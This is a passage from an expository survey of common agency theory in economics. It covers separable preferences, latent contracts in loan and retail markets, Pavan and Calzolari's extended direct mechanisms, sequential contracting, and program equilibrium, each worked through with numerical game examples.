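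Now suppose principal 1 offers the menu {b, c}. If principal 2 offers B, the agent is indifferent between b and c, and he takes b. If principal 2 offers A, he takes c and chooses x, which gives him 5 instead of 4. Principal 2 then gets only 1, so she keeps offering B. Principal 1 has no reason to change either, since she already gets 4, her highest payoff in the game.

The condition guarantees that c is always among the agent's favourites, but b ties with c only when principal 2 chooses B, and is worse than c when she chooses A and the agent's effort is x. In an erratum printed directly after the note by Attar and colleagues, Peters strengthened the condition to exclude this. Every item that ties for the agent's favourite must now remain a favourite whatever the other principals do and whatever the agent's effort and type.

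Attar and colleagues propose a different repair, which assumes that the agent is never indifferent to a change in one principal's offer, even when he can adjust his effort. The agent's part of Peters's original condition is then enough, even if the principals care about each other's actions. In a game with finitely many actions, almost any small change in the agent's payoffs would remove such indifference, but it is common when quantities and prices can vary continuously. They say that no existing model of common agency with hidden effort meets their conditions.

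### Separable preferences

A single offer cannot treat different types differently unless they choose different efforts. When types matter, a more natural question is whether ordinary direct mechanisms are enough. Attar, Majumdar and colleagues (2003), in *Common Agency games with separable preferences*, answer it with a condition they call weak separability. For every type θ, every two actions yᵢ and y′ᵢ of principal i, and every two combinations y₋ᵢ and y′₋ᵢ of the other principals' actions,

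U(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ, θ) > U(y′ᵢ, y₋ᵢ, θ) implies U(yᵢ, y′₋ᵢ, θ) > U(y′ᵢ, y′₋ᵢ, θ).

The agent's ranking of principal i's actions must not depend on what the other principals do. Unlike Peters's condition, this one lets the ranking vary with the agent's type and does not restrict the principals' preferences.

Under weak separability, what the agent wants from principal i depends only on his type, so his market information is no longer relevant to her. The game splits into single-principal problems, and the usual proof of the revelation principle works in each. The retailer in the two-wholesaler example, whose payoff is θ(d₁ + d₂), has separable preferences. Each wholesaler can ask him whether demand is high or low and choose 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low, which gives the same outcome as the menu {0, 1}. The agent's preferences are not separable in Martimort and Stole's A, B, C game, where he prefers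 B to C from one principal if the other chooses B, but C to B if the other chooses A.

Attar and colleagues suggest auctions as an application. A producer who can make as many units as he likes at a constant cost can judge each buyer's offer on its own. Separability fails if he has only one unit, because accepting one offer then means rejecting the rest.

When the agent also takes a hidden action, his ranking must not depend on that action either. This condition is not enough if the principals can make their contracts depend on his action. Attar and colleagues give an example in which a menu deters a deviation that direct mechanisms cannot.

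Separability restricts only strict preferences, so it doesn't prevent the problems that ties cause. In Peters's earlier game with actions a and b, the agent is always indifferent, so his preferences are separable. But he can threaten to choose a with one principal if the other deviates, and this threat supports an outcome that single offers cannot.

Peters observes that a completely indifferent agent can support any outcome that gives each principal at least what she can guarantee herself. Each principal can guarantee herself 1 by offering only b, so every outcome is possible except the one in which both choose a and get 0. To rule out such equilibria, an economist must assume either that there are no ties or that the agent breaks them without regard to the other principals' offers. The paper on separability appeared in 2008 as *Common agency games*, with "indifference" added to its subtitle.

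### A second loan that nobody takes

In most markets, how much an agent likes one offer depends on the others. A second insurance policy is worth less than the first, and a loan is more attractive to someone who plans not to repay it. Unchosen, or latent, contracts can then affect prices and quantities even when the agent is not indifferent between options.

Peters describes a lender who keeps competitors out by offering a loan that looks pointless. For example, suppose a borrower has a project that costs $100 and returns $150. He can instead default on all his loans, abandon the project and keep 20 cents of each dollar borrowed. Lender 1 offers him $100 in return for $108. He gets $42 if he repays and $20 if he defaults, so he repays.

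If this is lender 1's only offer, a competitor can take her customer by asking for $105. The borrower gets $45 if he switches and $40 if he takes both loans and defaults, so he switches.

Now suppose lender 1 also offers a second loan of $100, for which the borrower would have to repay $200. Without a competitor, he ignores it, because defaulting on two loans gives him only $40. But if a competitor also offers him $100, he takes all three loans and defaults. That gives him $60, whereas switching to the competitor would give him at most $50, even at zero interest. A competitor who foresees this stays out, and lender 1 keeps her profit of $8.

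The story is based on Parlour and Rajan's *Competition in Loan Contracts* (2001), although Peters notes that it is not exactly their argument. In their model, the threat of default can limit competition without an extra loan. The same happens in the example if the borrower keeps 30 cents of each dollar instead of 20. Defaulting on one loan from each lender then gives him $60, which is more than the $50 he could get by switching. Parlour and Rajan find that when default is attractive enough, lenders earn positive profits and may charge the monopoly price, and that adding lenders does not restore competition.

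In *Moral hazard and nonexclusive contracts*, Bisin and Guaitoli (2004) find something similar when financial firms cannot monitor their customers' other contracts. Either customers do not take the best action, or they deal with several firms at once and the firms make positive profits despite free entry. High profits in such a market are therefore not evidence of latent contracts.

### Unused parts of a price schedule

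*Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows how much unused options can matter when firms compete on quantity. Two retailers buy from the same manufacturer and sell an identical final good in the same market. Retailer i pays the manufacturer tᵢ for the quantity qᵢ, and her profit is P(q₁ + q₂)qᵢ − tᵢ, where P(q₁ + q₂) is the price at which consumers buy the total quantity. She can make her payment depend on her own quantity but not on her rival's.

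The main result relies on these assumptions:

- Everyone knows the manufacturer's costs.
- He must accept both contracts or neither.
- The retailers offer smooth payment schedules that cover a wide range of quantities.
- Nobody randomises, and both retailers sell the same quantity in equilibrium.

The manufacturer's cost is

C = θ(q₁ + q₂) + ½(q₁² + q₂²) + λq₁q₂.

If λ is positive, the two retailers' orders are substitutes for him, because filling one makes the other more expensive to fill. If λ is negative, they are complements.

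When retailer 1 changes her order, the manufacturer may also change how much he supplies to retailer 2. Let r be the change in q₂ for each extra unit of q₁. Retailer 1's best quantity then satisfies

P + q₁P′(1 + r) = marginal cost of q₁.

The curvature of retailer 2's payment schedule determines r. If she offers a single quantity at a single price, q₂ cannot change, so r is 0. The equation then describes Cournot competition, in which each firm takes the other's quantity as given. If r is −1, any reduction by one retailer leads to an equal increase by the other. The total quantity stays the same, so neither can raise the consumer price by selling less, and the price equals marginal cost. The 2001 version calls this the Bertrand outcome. If r is 1, the two quantities move together, and each retailer chooses what a monopolist would.

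For example, let P = 73 − q₁ − q₂ and θ = 10. Each retailer's quantity is then 63 ÷ (4 + λ + r):

| Manufacturer's response | Substitutes, λ = ½ | Complements, λ = −½ |
|---|---|---|
| r = −1 (price equals marginal cost) | 18 | Not an equilibrium |
| r = 0 (Cournot) | 14 | 18 |
| r = 1 (monopoly) | Not an equilibrium | 14 |

With substitutes, every quantity from 14 to 18 is an equilibrium. With complements, so is every quantity from 14, the monopoly quantity, to 18, the Cournot quantity. The sign of λ limits how q₂ can respond when retailer 1 orders less. With substitutes, the smaller order makes it cheaper to supply retailer 2, so q₂ rises or stays the same. With complements, it makes supplying retailer 2 more expensive, so q₂ falls or stays the same.

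To see how a schedule supports the quantity of 18 with substitutes, suppose retailer 2 offers a marginal payment of $37 at 18 units, rising by 50 cents with each further unit. When both retailers buy 18, the manufacturer's marginal cost of supplying her is also $37. If retailer 1 orders one unit less, that marginal cost falls by 50 cents. Each extra unit the manufacturer sells to retailer 2 raises his marginal cost by $1 but her marginal payment by only 50 cents, so he sells her exactly one more. The total stays at 36, and the consumer price doesn't change.

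Of retailer 2's offers, the manufacturer accepts only the one for 18 units in equilibrium. If the retailers can use only direct mechanisms, each offers one quantity and one price, since the manufacturer has only one type. The Cournot quantity is then the only equilibrium.

The effect also depends on the retailers selling in the same market. If they sell in separate markets, Martimort and Stole find that the only symmetric equilibrium maximises the joint profit of the retailers and the manufacturer, and single offers are enough to reach it. A small change in q₂ then has no direct effect on retailer 1's revenue. It also has a negligible effect on the manufacturer's payoff, because he has already chosen q₂ to maximise that payoff. Retailer 1 therefore has no reason to care how he adjusts q₂.

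The later version, *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2003), concentrates on perfect substitutes and also lets the manufacturer accept just one contract. If each retailer makes a single offer, there is no equilibrium without randismising in which the manufacturer serves both, because one retailer could gain by ordering more and inducing him to drop the other. If there is an equilibrium in which he serves only one, the retailers bid away all their profit to be that one. With full payment schedules, every quantity from the Cournot level to the competitive level is again possible, and the retailers share the market. Unused offers can then protect the retailers' profits.

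### Trade without exclusive contracts

The same problem can arise between sellers who do not affect each other directly. Suppose a buyer values one unit at $15, two at $24 and three or more at $25. Each of two sellers can make at most two units, the first for $2 and the second for another $8. Two units therefore cost least when each seller makes one.

If each seller offers only one unit, she can charge $9, the value of a second unit to the buyer, and earn $7. But a seller who instead offered two units for slightly less than $18 would earn almost $8, because the buyer would drop her rival. So both sellers cannot sell through single offers in equilibrium.

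Now let each seller offer one unit at a price p and two units for 2p. The buyer still takes one unit from each. Neither seller can charge more than p for one unit, because the buyer would then buy both units from the other. As long as p is no more than $8, neither seller gains by trying to sell him both units. Every price from $2 to $8 is therefore an equilibrium. The quantities are the same in each, but each seller's profit ranges from $0 to $6, depending on the price of a two-unit package that nobody buys. *Trading with a common agent under complete information* (Chiesa and Denicolò, 2009) characterises the equilibria of trading games of this kind.

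When the agent has private information, latent contracts can also affect which types trade. Suppose the owner of a divisible good knows whether its quality is high or low, and the two are equally likely. A high-quality good is worth $5 to him and $8 to buyers, and a low-quality good is worth $2 to him and $4 to buyers. Buyers who cannot tell the difference value the good at $6 on average. If they all offer $6 for all of it, both types sell.

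One buyer might try to attract only the good type by offering $5.20 for 80 per cent of the good. An owner of good quality would keep the remaining 20 per cent, worth $1 to him, for a total of $6.20. An owner of bad quality would get only $5.60 from this offer, so he would rather sell everything to another buyer for $6. The first buyer would then pay $5.20 for something worth $6.40 to him.

This works only if the owner cannot sell the remaining 20 per cent. If the other buyers will take any fraction at the same rate of $6 for the whole, he can sell that 20 per cent for $1.20. Both types then accept the new offer, since it brings their total to $6.40. The deviating buyer pays $5.20 for something worth only $4.80 on average. Nobody sells just 20 per cent in equilibrium, but the option to do so sustains the common price by making this deviation unprofitable.

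In *Nonexclusive Competition in the Market for Lemons*, Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2011) study a more general market of this kind. They find that when owners can trade with several buyers, all trade takes place at a single price, as in George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. When each owner can trade with only one buyer, the types separate, and owners of better goods sell only part of what they have.

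### Are unused contracts plausible?

A principal who knows the agent's type can add unused options to her menu without lowering her own payoff, so models place few limits on them. This makes some of the equilibria hard to believe. In the numerical example with substitutes, each retailer earns $343 at the Cournot quantity and $243 when price equals marginal cost. When the manufacturer must accept both contracts or neither, the retailers would both be better off without the unused options that lead to the $243 profit.

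Martimort and Stole raise two further doubts. They argue that if a retailer could respond after her rival deviated, she would not carry out the aggressive threat in her schedule, and only the Cournot outcome would remain. This argument changes the model, because a principal in the original cannot revise her offer. Writing costs could have the same effect, because a principal who pays for each additional option will include only those she expects the agent to choose. Martimort and Stole consider this argument somewhat contrived, since a schedule with only three parameters can support any of the equilibria.

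When the agent has private information, principals have an ordinary reason to offer several options. If the retailers do not know the manufacturer's cost, different types choose different quantities, so changing one part of a schedule affects what some type produces. The retailers can no longer choose the schedule's curvature freely, and in the 2003 version the range of equilibrium quantities shrinks for every type except the most efficient. In the 2001 version, Martimort and Stole find that only one equilibrium remains as the range of possible costs grows without limit. Many of the equilibria therefore depend on the principals knowing the agent's type exactly.

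It also matters whether a principal could afford to honour an unused offer. The buyers who will take any fraction of a good at the common price break even on average if both types sell them the last 20 per cent. Their offer is an ordinary price per unit, so they need no strategic motive to make it. In the example with two sellers, a package of two units costs $10 to make, so carrying out the threat to supply it for 2p makes a profit if p is above $5 and a loss if p is lower. Lender 1's threat is the least convincing, because if a competitor did enter, the borrower would default on both of her loans too.

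Some recent methods for solving these games leave out all unused contracts, which removes both the lender's threat and the ordinary per-unit price.

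## 2003–2010: asking the agent which contracts he chose elsewhere

The menu theorem lets economists consider only menus, but they still have to work out what the agent chooses from each one. Universal mechanisms record his choices in full, in a language too complex to use. Pavan and Calzolari developed an intermediate approach, which they first circulated in 2003 and published in final form in 2010. Each principal asks the agent his type and which contracts he is choosing with the other principals, but not what else they offered him.

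This is enough to repair Martimort and Stole's A, B, C game, in which ordinary direct mechanisms lose the outcome (B, B). Suppose principal 1 asks the agent which action he is taking from principal 2, and responds as follows:

| Agent reports | Principal 1 chooses | If the report is true, he gets | With principal 1's other action, he would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 10 | 2 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 |
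| C | C | 0 | 0 |

The agent never gains by lying. If both principals use this rule, he tells each that he is taking B from the other, and both choose B. A principal who switches to A loses 1, because the agent truthfully reports the switch to her rival, who responds with C.

### Extended direct mechanisms

Let δᵢ be the contract the agent gets from principal i, and δ₋ᵢ the contracts he gets from all the others. In an extended direct mechanism, a message is a pair (θ, δ₋ᵢ), and the rule φᵢ assigns a contract to each pair. The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for every pair,

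φᵢ(θ, δ₋ᵢ) maximises V(δᵢ, δ₋ᵢ, θ) over all the contracts δᵢ that φᵢ can produce.

An agent of type θ who really has the contracts δ₋ᵢ then gets the best contract available from principal i by telling her the truth. An economist can check this condition for one principal without knowing what the others have offered. (In Myerson's example with two corporations, by contrast, an agent's honesty depended on what the other principal did.)

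The agent's report to principal 1 describes what he gets from principal 2, which depends in turn on his report to principal 2 about principal 1. He can resolve this circularity by choosing the combination of contracts he likes best and then describing it. If (δ₁, δ₂) is his best combination, δ₁ must be a best choice for him given δ₂, and δ₂ a best choice given δ₁. If there are no ties, truthful reports therefore lead to that combination. Pavan and Calzolari call an equilibrium truthful if the agent reports honestly to every non-deviating principal whenever at most one principal has deviated from her equilibrium mechanism.

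The agent describes contracts, not mechanisms, so there is no infinite regress. The environment fixes the set of contracts, which doesn't grow when a rival asks more elaborate questions. With two principals, two types and ten possible contracts, a principal needs 2 × 10 = 20 messages, whatever her rival does. There are 10²⁰ ways to assign contracts to these messages, but few are incentive compatible. If the agent is never indifferent, the set of contracts a mechanism can produce determines its response to every message, so there is at most one incentive-compatible mechanism for each of the 1,023 possible menus.

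### Strategies that depend only on what affects payoffs

The agent's reports omit the contracts he declined from a rival. This loses nothing if those contracts do not affect what he chooses from the other principals. Pavan and Calzolari call his strategy Markov if his choice from a principal's menu depends only on the menu, his type and the contracts he is choosing elsewhere.

Unused contracts can still matter under a Markov strategy. In the earlier example of trade without exclusive contracts, each of two sellers offered one unit for p and two units for 2p. Written as an extended direct mechanism, a seller's offer gives the buyer one unit for p if he reports buying one from her rival, and two units for 2p if he reports buying none. The buyer does not make the second report in equilibrium, but he would if the rival charged too much.

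The main result, their Theorem 2, has two parts:

- Take any equilibrium in menus in which no principal randomises over menus, the agent doesn't randomise over contracts, and his strategy is Markov. Some truthful equilibrium in extended direct mechanisms gives the same outcome.
- Any equilibrium outcome in extended direct mechanisms is also an equilibrium outcome when principals can offer every menu.

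The proof of the first part starts with the equilibrium menus. For each report (θ, δ₋ᵢ), let principal i's mechanism give the agent what he would have taken from her menu. This is a single contract because his strategy is Markov. The mechanism may omit some of the menu's contracts, but only those he would never have taken, whatever he had elsewhere. If a principal deviates to another extended direct mechanism, let the agent choose as he would have if she had offered the same contracts as a menu. Her payoff is then the same as from deviating to that menu, which was not profitable in the original equilibrium.

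The proof of the second part replaces each mechanism with the menu of contracts it can produce. This gives a principal new options, since a menu may include a contract that is not the best one on it for any report. If she offers such a menu, the agent can respond as if she had offered a mechanism that gives him, for each report, one of the best contracts on the menu. She could have offered that mechanism before, so she doesn't gain. The equilibria therefore don't depend on restricting what principals can offer.

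### Two firms and a trade policy

Pavan and Calzolari introduce their method with a lobbying game. A policymaker chooses between protection and free trade. Two domestic firms try to influence him by promising how aggressively they will compete under each policy, where aᵢ = 1 is the most aggressive business plan and aᵢ = 0 the least. Everyone knows the payoffs:

| | Protection | Free trade |
|---|---|---|
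| Firm 1 | a₁(1 − a₂/2) − a₂ | a₁(a₂ − ½) − a₂ − 1 |
| Firm 2 | a₂(a₁ − ½) − a₁ | a₂(1 − a₁/2) − a₁ − 1 |
| Policymaker | 1 + a₂(2a₁ − 1) | 10/3 + a₁(a₂ − 2) − a₂/2 |

If each firm offers a single contract and nobody randomises, both firms are fully aggressive in every equilibrium. The policymaker then chooses either protection, which gives each firm −½ and him 2, or free trade, which gives each firm −3/2 and him 11/6.

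The firms would do better if they could restrain each other. Under protection, however, firm 1 always gains from being more aggressive, and once a₁ is above ½, so does firm 2. Firm 2 can't see firm 1's plan, but it can ask the policymaker. Pavan and Calzolari propose these mechanisms:

| | Protection | Free trade |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses | ½ | 1 |
| Firm 2 chooses | 1 if the policymaker reports a₁ above ½, otherwise 0 | 1 |

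The intended outcome is protection with a₁ = ½ and a₂ = 0, which gives payoffs of ½ to firm 1, −½ to firm 2 and 1 to the policymaker.

Neither firm can gain by deviating. If firm 1 chooses more than ½ under protection, the policymaker wants firm 2 to be aggressive, because 2a₁ − 1 is positive. He reports the change, a₂ rises to 1, and firm 1 gets at most −½. If firm 1 chooses less than ½, it gets a₁, which is less than before. A lottery over business plans doesn't help, since only the average of a₁ matters under protection. Firm 2 gets −½ under protection whatever it does, because a₁ − ½ is zero. Under free trade, neither firm can get more than −3/2 against the other's mechanism.

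This outcome requires the policymaker to choose protection, but with the published payoffs he gets only 1 from protection and 11/6 from free trade. No other contracts can support the outcome, because free trade gives him at least 4/3 whatever the firms do.

The example works if 7/3 replaces 10/3 in his payoff from free trade. He then gets 5/6 from free trade under these mechanisms, so he prefers protection, and the firms' incentives are the same as before. The change also removes the single-offer equilibrium with free trade, because firm 1 can now ensure protection by promising to be fully aggressive under both policies. This gives it at least −½, while free trade never gives it more than −1. The only remaining outcome with single offers gives the firms −½ each, or −1 together, whereas they can get 0 together with extended mechanisms.

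A second example in the same paper needs no correction. Two principals each choose an incentive scheme of high, medium or low power for the same agent, who then chooses an effort that neither can see. He works hard only if at least one scheme is high-powered. Taking his effort into account, the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent are:

| | Principal 2: high | Principal 2: medium | Principal 2: low |
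|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: high** | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| **Principal 1: medium** | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 1 |
| **Principal 1: low** | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 6, 4 |

If each principal makes a single offer and doesn't randomise, the only equilibrium is for principal 1 to choose high and principal 2 to choose medium. Everyone would do at least as well if principal 1 chose medium and principal 2 chose high, but principal 1 would then switch to low and get 6.

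Principal 2 can prevent this by asking the agent which scheme he has taken from principal 1, then choosing low if he reports low and high otherwise. If principal 1 switches to low, the agent reports it truthfully, because he gets 4 if both schemes are low and only 2 if principal 2's is high. Principal 1 then gets 3 instead of 6. Principal 1 likewise chooses medium if the agent reports that principal 2's scheme is high, and high otherwise, so principal 2 cannot gain by switching either. The outcome in which everyone gets 5 is now an equilibrium.

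As in the A, B, C game, this depends on excluding lotteries from the contracts. If principal 1 offered a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of medium and a 10 per cent chance of low, the agent would still take high from principal 2, and principal 1's expected payoff would be 5.1.

### When the restriction costs nothing

A rational agent's choice can depend on the offers he declined only when he is indifferent between contracts. If every menu has a single best contract for each type and each set of contracts he chooses from other principals, all his strategies are Markov, and Theorem 2 covers every equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

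When ties are possible, the agent can use them to punish a principal who deviates. Under a Markov strategy, he must break a given tie in the same way whoever has deviated. Pavan and Calzolari show that this loses no outcomes, again without randomising, if everyone knows his type and a condition called uniform punishment holds. The condition is that among the contracts that tie for best on principal i's menu, one is at least as bad as the rest for every other principal at once. (If the agent also chooses an effort, the comparison assumes that he breaks ties between effort levels against the principal in question.)

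With two principals, the condition always holds, since there is only one other principal to punish. It also holds for any number of retailers who buy from one manufacturer and sell in the same market, because if the manufacturer is indifferent between several quantities for one retailer, the largest is the worst for all of that retailer's competitors.

Three principals are enough for it to fail. In an example from the paper, principal 1 chooses t, m or b and gets 1 whatever happens. Principal 2 chooses l or r, and principal 3 chooses s or d. Three combinations give the agent his highest payoff:

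| Actions of principals 1, 2 and 3 | Principal 2 gets | Principal 3 gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, l, s | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| m, r, d | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| b, r, d | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent gets at most 4 from any other combination. Suppose all three principals offer their full menus and he takes t, l and s. If principal 2 offers only r, he punishes her with m and d. If principal 3 offers only d, he punishes her with b and r. He takes r from principal 2 and d from principal 3 in both cases, but he takes m from principal 1 in the first case and b in the second. A Markov strategy doesn't allow this. If he always combined r and d with m, principal 3 could get 5 by deviating, and if he always combined them with b, principal 2 could.

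Private information causes a separate problem, even with two principals. In another of their examples, the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent are:

| | Low type, l | Low type, r | High type, l | High type, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | −2, 0, 2 |
| **b** | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |

Principal 1 chooses t or b, and principal 2 chooses l or r. Suppose the agent's two types are equally likely and both principals offer full menus. The low type then takes b and r, and the high type takes t and l, so principal 1's expected payoff is 1.5.

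Principal 1 would like to offer only t, because the low type would then switch to l, raising her payoff from him from 1 to 2. The high type gets 2 with either l or r, so he can deter her by switching to r, which would make her expected payoff 0. But he already combines t with l in equilibrium, so a Markov strategy requires him to keep doing so. Principal 1 then expects 2 from the deviation, and the equilibrium fails under Markov strategies.

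To deal with such cases, Pavan and Calzolari introduce a condition called conformity to equilibrium. If a principal offers her equilibrium menu and the agent is taking his equilibrium contracts from all the others, he must take his equilibrium contract from her too. This condition excludes the high type's threat by assumption. Any equilibrium outcome that satisfies it can also arise with a Markov strategy, with or without private information, if uniform punishment holds and nobody randomises.

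Conformity is a weaker assumption than the "conservative behaviour" that Attar and colleagues assumed in their work on separable preferences. Under conservative behaviour, the agent keeps his equilibrium contracts with all the principals who haven't deviated whenever this is optimal for him. Under conformity, he may change those contracts if the deviation leads him to choose a different contract with the deviating principal.

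### Asking for more

For the remaining cases, one extension also asks the agent to name the principal who has deviated, if any. In the example with three principals, if the agent reports r and d, principal 1 can respond with m when the agent names principal 2 and with b when he names principal 3. The agent is willing to name the right one because he gets 5 either way. Pavan and Calzolari prove that these mechanisms reproduce every outcome of the menu game in which nobody randomises over menus or contracts, whether or not the agent's strategy is Markov.

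If the agent randomises, he may want different contracts from the same principal while making the same report. In the following game, he gets 1 from every combination except b and r:

| | Principal 2: l | Principal 2: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: t** | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Principal 1: b** | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |

Suppose both principals offer full menus and the agent chooses each of the other three combinations with probability 1/3. Principal 1's expected payoff is then 4/3 and principal 2's is 1/3. A principal who removes an option gets less, because the agent then chooses the combination that is worse for her.

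A principal can preserve this outcome by answering a report with a set of contracts and letting the agent pick one. Principal 1 offers him {t, b} if he reports l, and {t} if he reports r. Principal 2 offers {l, r} if he reports t, and {l} if he reports b. Each set contains every available contract that is best for him given his report. Such mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the menu game, including those in which the principals randomise over menus. This result is as general as the menu theorem. Each principal's offer is again partly a menu, but it also shows which contracts the agent would consider in each situation.

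### An application to competing sellers

The basic mechanisms are most useful when a short report can replace the full description of a contract. Pavan and Calzolari study two sellers of complementary goods and a buyer whose utility is

θ(q₁ + q₂) + λq₁q₂ − t₁ − t₂,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Producing q units costs a seller q²/2, and contracts cannot include lotteries. The buyer's value for a further unit of good 1 is θ + λq₂. For the quantity schedules they consider, this one number is all that seller 1 needs to ask for.

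They use this to show that no equilibrium with a Markov strategy lets the sellers reach the quantities that maximise their joint profit. Earlier proofs had assumed smooth price schedules, so the result might have depended on that assumption.

A numerical example shows why it holds. Let θ be equally likely to take any value between 2 and 3, and let λ be ½. A merged seller would sell type θ a quantity of 4θ − 6 of each good, so type 2.5 would buy 4 of each. He values the last unit of good 1 at 2.5 + ½ × 4 = $4.50, and it costs $4 to make. Selling it to him also makes his package more attractive to higher types, so the merged seller must leave them a larger surplus to keep them from imitating him. This costs her 50 cents, so she just breaks even on the last unit.

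A separate seller of good 1 has a further cost. If type 2.5 buys one more unit from her, his value for good 2 rises by 50 cents, and he buys two-thirds of a unit more from her rival. Higher types value these extra units of good 2 more than he does, so imitating him becomes even more attractive to them. Seller 1 must leave them two-thirds more surplus than the merged seller would, which costs her another 33 cents. She loses 33 cents on the last unit, so she prefers to sell less. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the rival's tariff, because the joint-profit quantities determine how much more of good 2 the buyer takes.

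### Do the excluded equilibria matter?

Pavan and Calzolari write that they "seriously doubt their relevance in applications". They find it implausible that, once a buyer has decided what to buy from one seller, the packages he turned down there would affect what he buys from another. They also regard outcomes that depend on randomising as fragile, because a principal who can offer lotteries can usually break the agent's indifference. In the last game above, principal 1 could offer an even lottery between t and b. The agent would then strictly prefer l, and principal 1's payoff would rise from 4/3 to 1.5.

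The argument about lotteries applies only where principals can use lotteries, which Pavan and Calzolari rule out in their own model of competing sellers. Their restriction to Markov strategies is an assumption about how the agent breaks ties and does not follow from rationality. Feng likewise calls similar conditions in his own model substantive restrictions on how the agent chooses after a deviation. The excluded behaviour can be plausible. In the example with three principals, the agent only has to remember which of them changed her offer, and retaliating against her leaves him no worse off.

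The restriction also allows some equilibria that depend on a tie. In the game from Peters's 2000 paper where the agent gets 0 whatever happens, he can use a Markov strategy to hold the principals to payoffs of 2 and 1, although both could have had 3. He always takes a from principal 1, and he takes b from principal 2 unless principal 1 gives him b, in which case he takes a from principal 2. This fits the general result, since the game has two principals and no private information.

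It is also unclear how much these mechanisms help in finding equilibria. Peters objected in 2011 that the tools developed for common agency, including these mechanisms, have too little structure to characterise the outcomes they can support. Feng looks for equilibria by solving for each principal's best mechanism given her rivals' offers, and finds that letting the agent report rival contracts adds nothing to this search. Such reports do help in describing an equilibrium that is already known. Ordinary direct mechanisms recover only part of a menu, but mechanisms that also ask for rival contracts can reproduce all of it, including unused contracts, if the menu has no more items than there are combinations of outcomes with the other principals.

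### Principals who contract in turn

In many markets the agent deals with one principal before he meets the next. Pavan and Calzolari (2009) study this case in *Sequential contracting with multiple principals*, mainly under private contracting, where later principals see neither the earlier mechanisms nor what the agent agreed to. They find that menus are again enough to reproduce every equilibrium outcome, and that principals don't need to randomise over them.

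The agent now reports his type and the decisions he has made with earlier principals. According to the 2007 draft of *Sequential Contracting with Multiple Principals*, a principal can respond with a set of contracts that are equally good for an agent with that history, and let him choose one. If his strategy is Markov, a single contract is enough. Restricting him to Markov strategies involves no loss of generality when contracts contain no lotteries and he does not randomise over effort.

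The change in timing also removes some threats. In the simultaneous game, the agent sees every offer before he chooses anything, so he can punish any principal by changing what he takes from another. In the sequential game, he commits to the first principal before the second makes her offer. If the A, B, C game took place in this order, the outcome in which both principals choose B would no longer be an equilibrium. Once the agent had taken B from principal 1, principal 2 could offer only A and get a payoff of 2, because the agent could no longer punish her by exchanging B for C.

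Calzolari and Pavan (2008), in *On the use of menus in sequential common agency*, give two examples of sequential models in which simple menus miss some equilibria. They suggest either refining the equilibrium concept or letting principals add recommendations to their menus.

The timing of offers can also affect efficiency. In *Sequential Common Agency* (1998), Prat and Rustichini consider principals who promise an agent money for particular actions, as in Bernheim and Whinston's menu auctions, but announce their promises one after another. All equilibria of this sequential game are efficient, while the simultaneous game also has inefficient ones.

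An earlier principal may also be able to decide what later ones learn about the agent. Calzolari and Pavan (2004), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, find that the first of two sellers should keep everything she learns about a buyer private if she has no stake in his later trade, his values for the two sellers' goods are positively correlated, and his preferences in the later relationship are separable. If any of these conditions fails, then for some preferences she does better by disclosing some of what she knows.

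## 2004–2015: contracts that refer directly to other contracts

In the models described so far, a principal can respond to a rival's offer only through the agent, who asks the principal for something different when the rival's offer changes. Some real contracts refer to rivals directly. Shops promise to match their competitors' prices, and trade agreements such as GATT commit a country to cut its tariffs when others cut theirs. Pennsylvania exempts out-of-state commuters from its taxes if their home state exempts Pennsylvanians.

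The pricing examples of Peck and Peters showed that such promises may have several consistent outcomes or none. Suppose two shops each promise to charge $9 if the other does, and to sell at cost otherwise. They keep their promises if both charge $9, but also if both sell at cost. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with no consistent outcome, in which one player promises to match her opponent's action and the opponent promises to do the opposite of hers.

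These promises are circular because each refers to what the rival does, which depends on the promise itself. In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to avoid the circle with an infinite hierarchy, in which rules at each level respond to the rival's rule one level down. Later authors avoided it more simply by having a contract refer to the rival's contract instead of her action. This works because the rival chooses her contract before anyone acts.

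### Programs that read each other

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for players 1 and 2:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Without commitments, both defect and get 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

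In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a computer program that chooses an action for her. A computer can compare the text of these programs as well as run them. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. Both players then get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither program has to predict what the other will do, which avoids circularity. The programs also contain no loops, so they always reach a decision.

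For games with any number of players, Tennenholtz writes one program that lists the strategy each player should use, along with a punishment for any player whose program differs from the rest. The punishment holds her to her minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can impose on her if she responds to their strategies as well as she can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. He proves that any payoffs the players could get by randomising independently are possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least her minmax payoff.

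Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The original folk theorems are about repeated games, where players cooperate because they would otherwise face punishment in later rounds. Tennenholtz's players act only once, but their programs can detect a deviation before anyone acts.

### Choosing from a set of devices

Independent randomising is inefficient in some games. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players can each fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, she gets 10 and the other gets 0. When each fights with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is never more than 3⅛. They could expect 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who fights.

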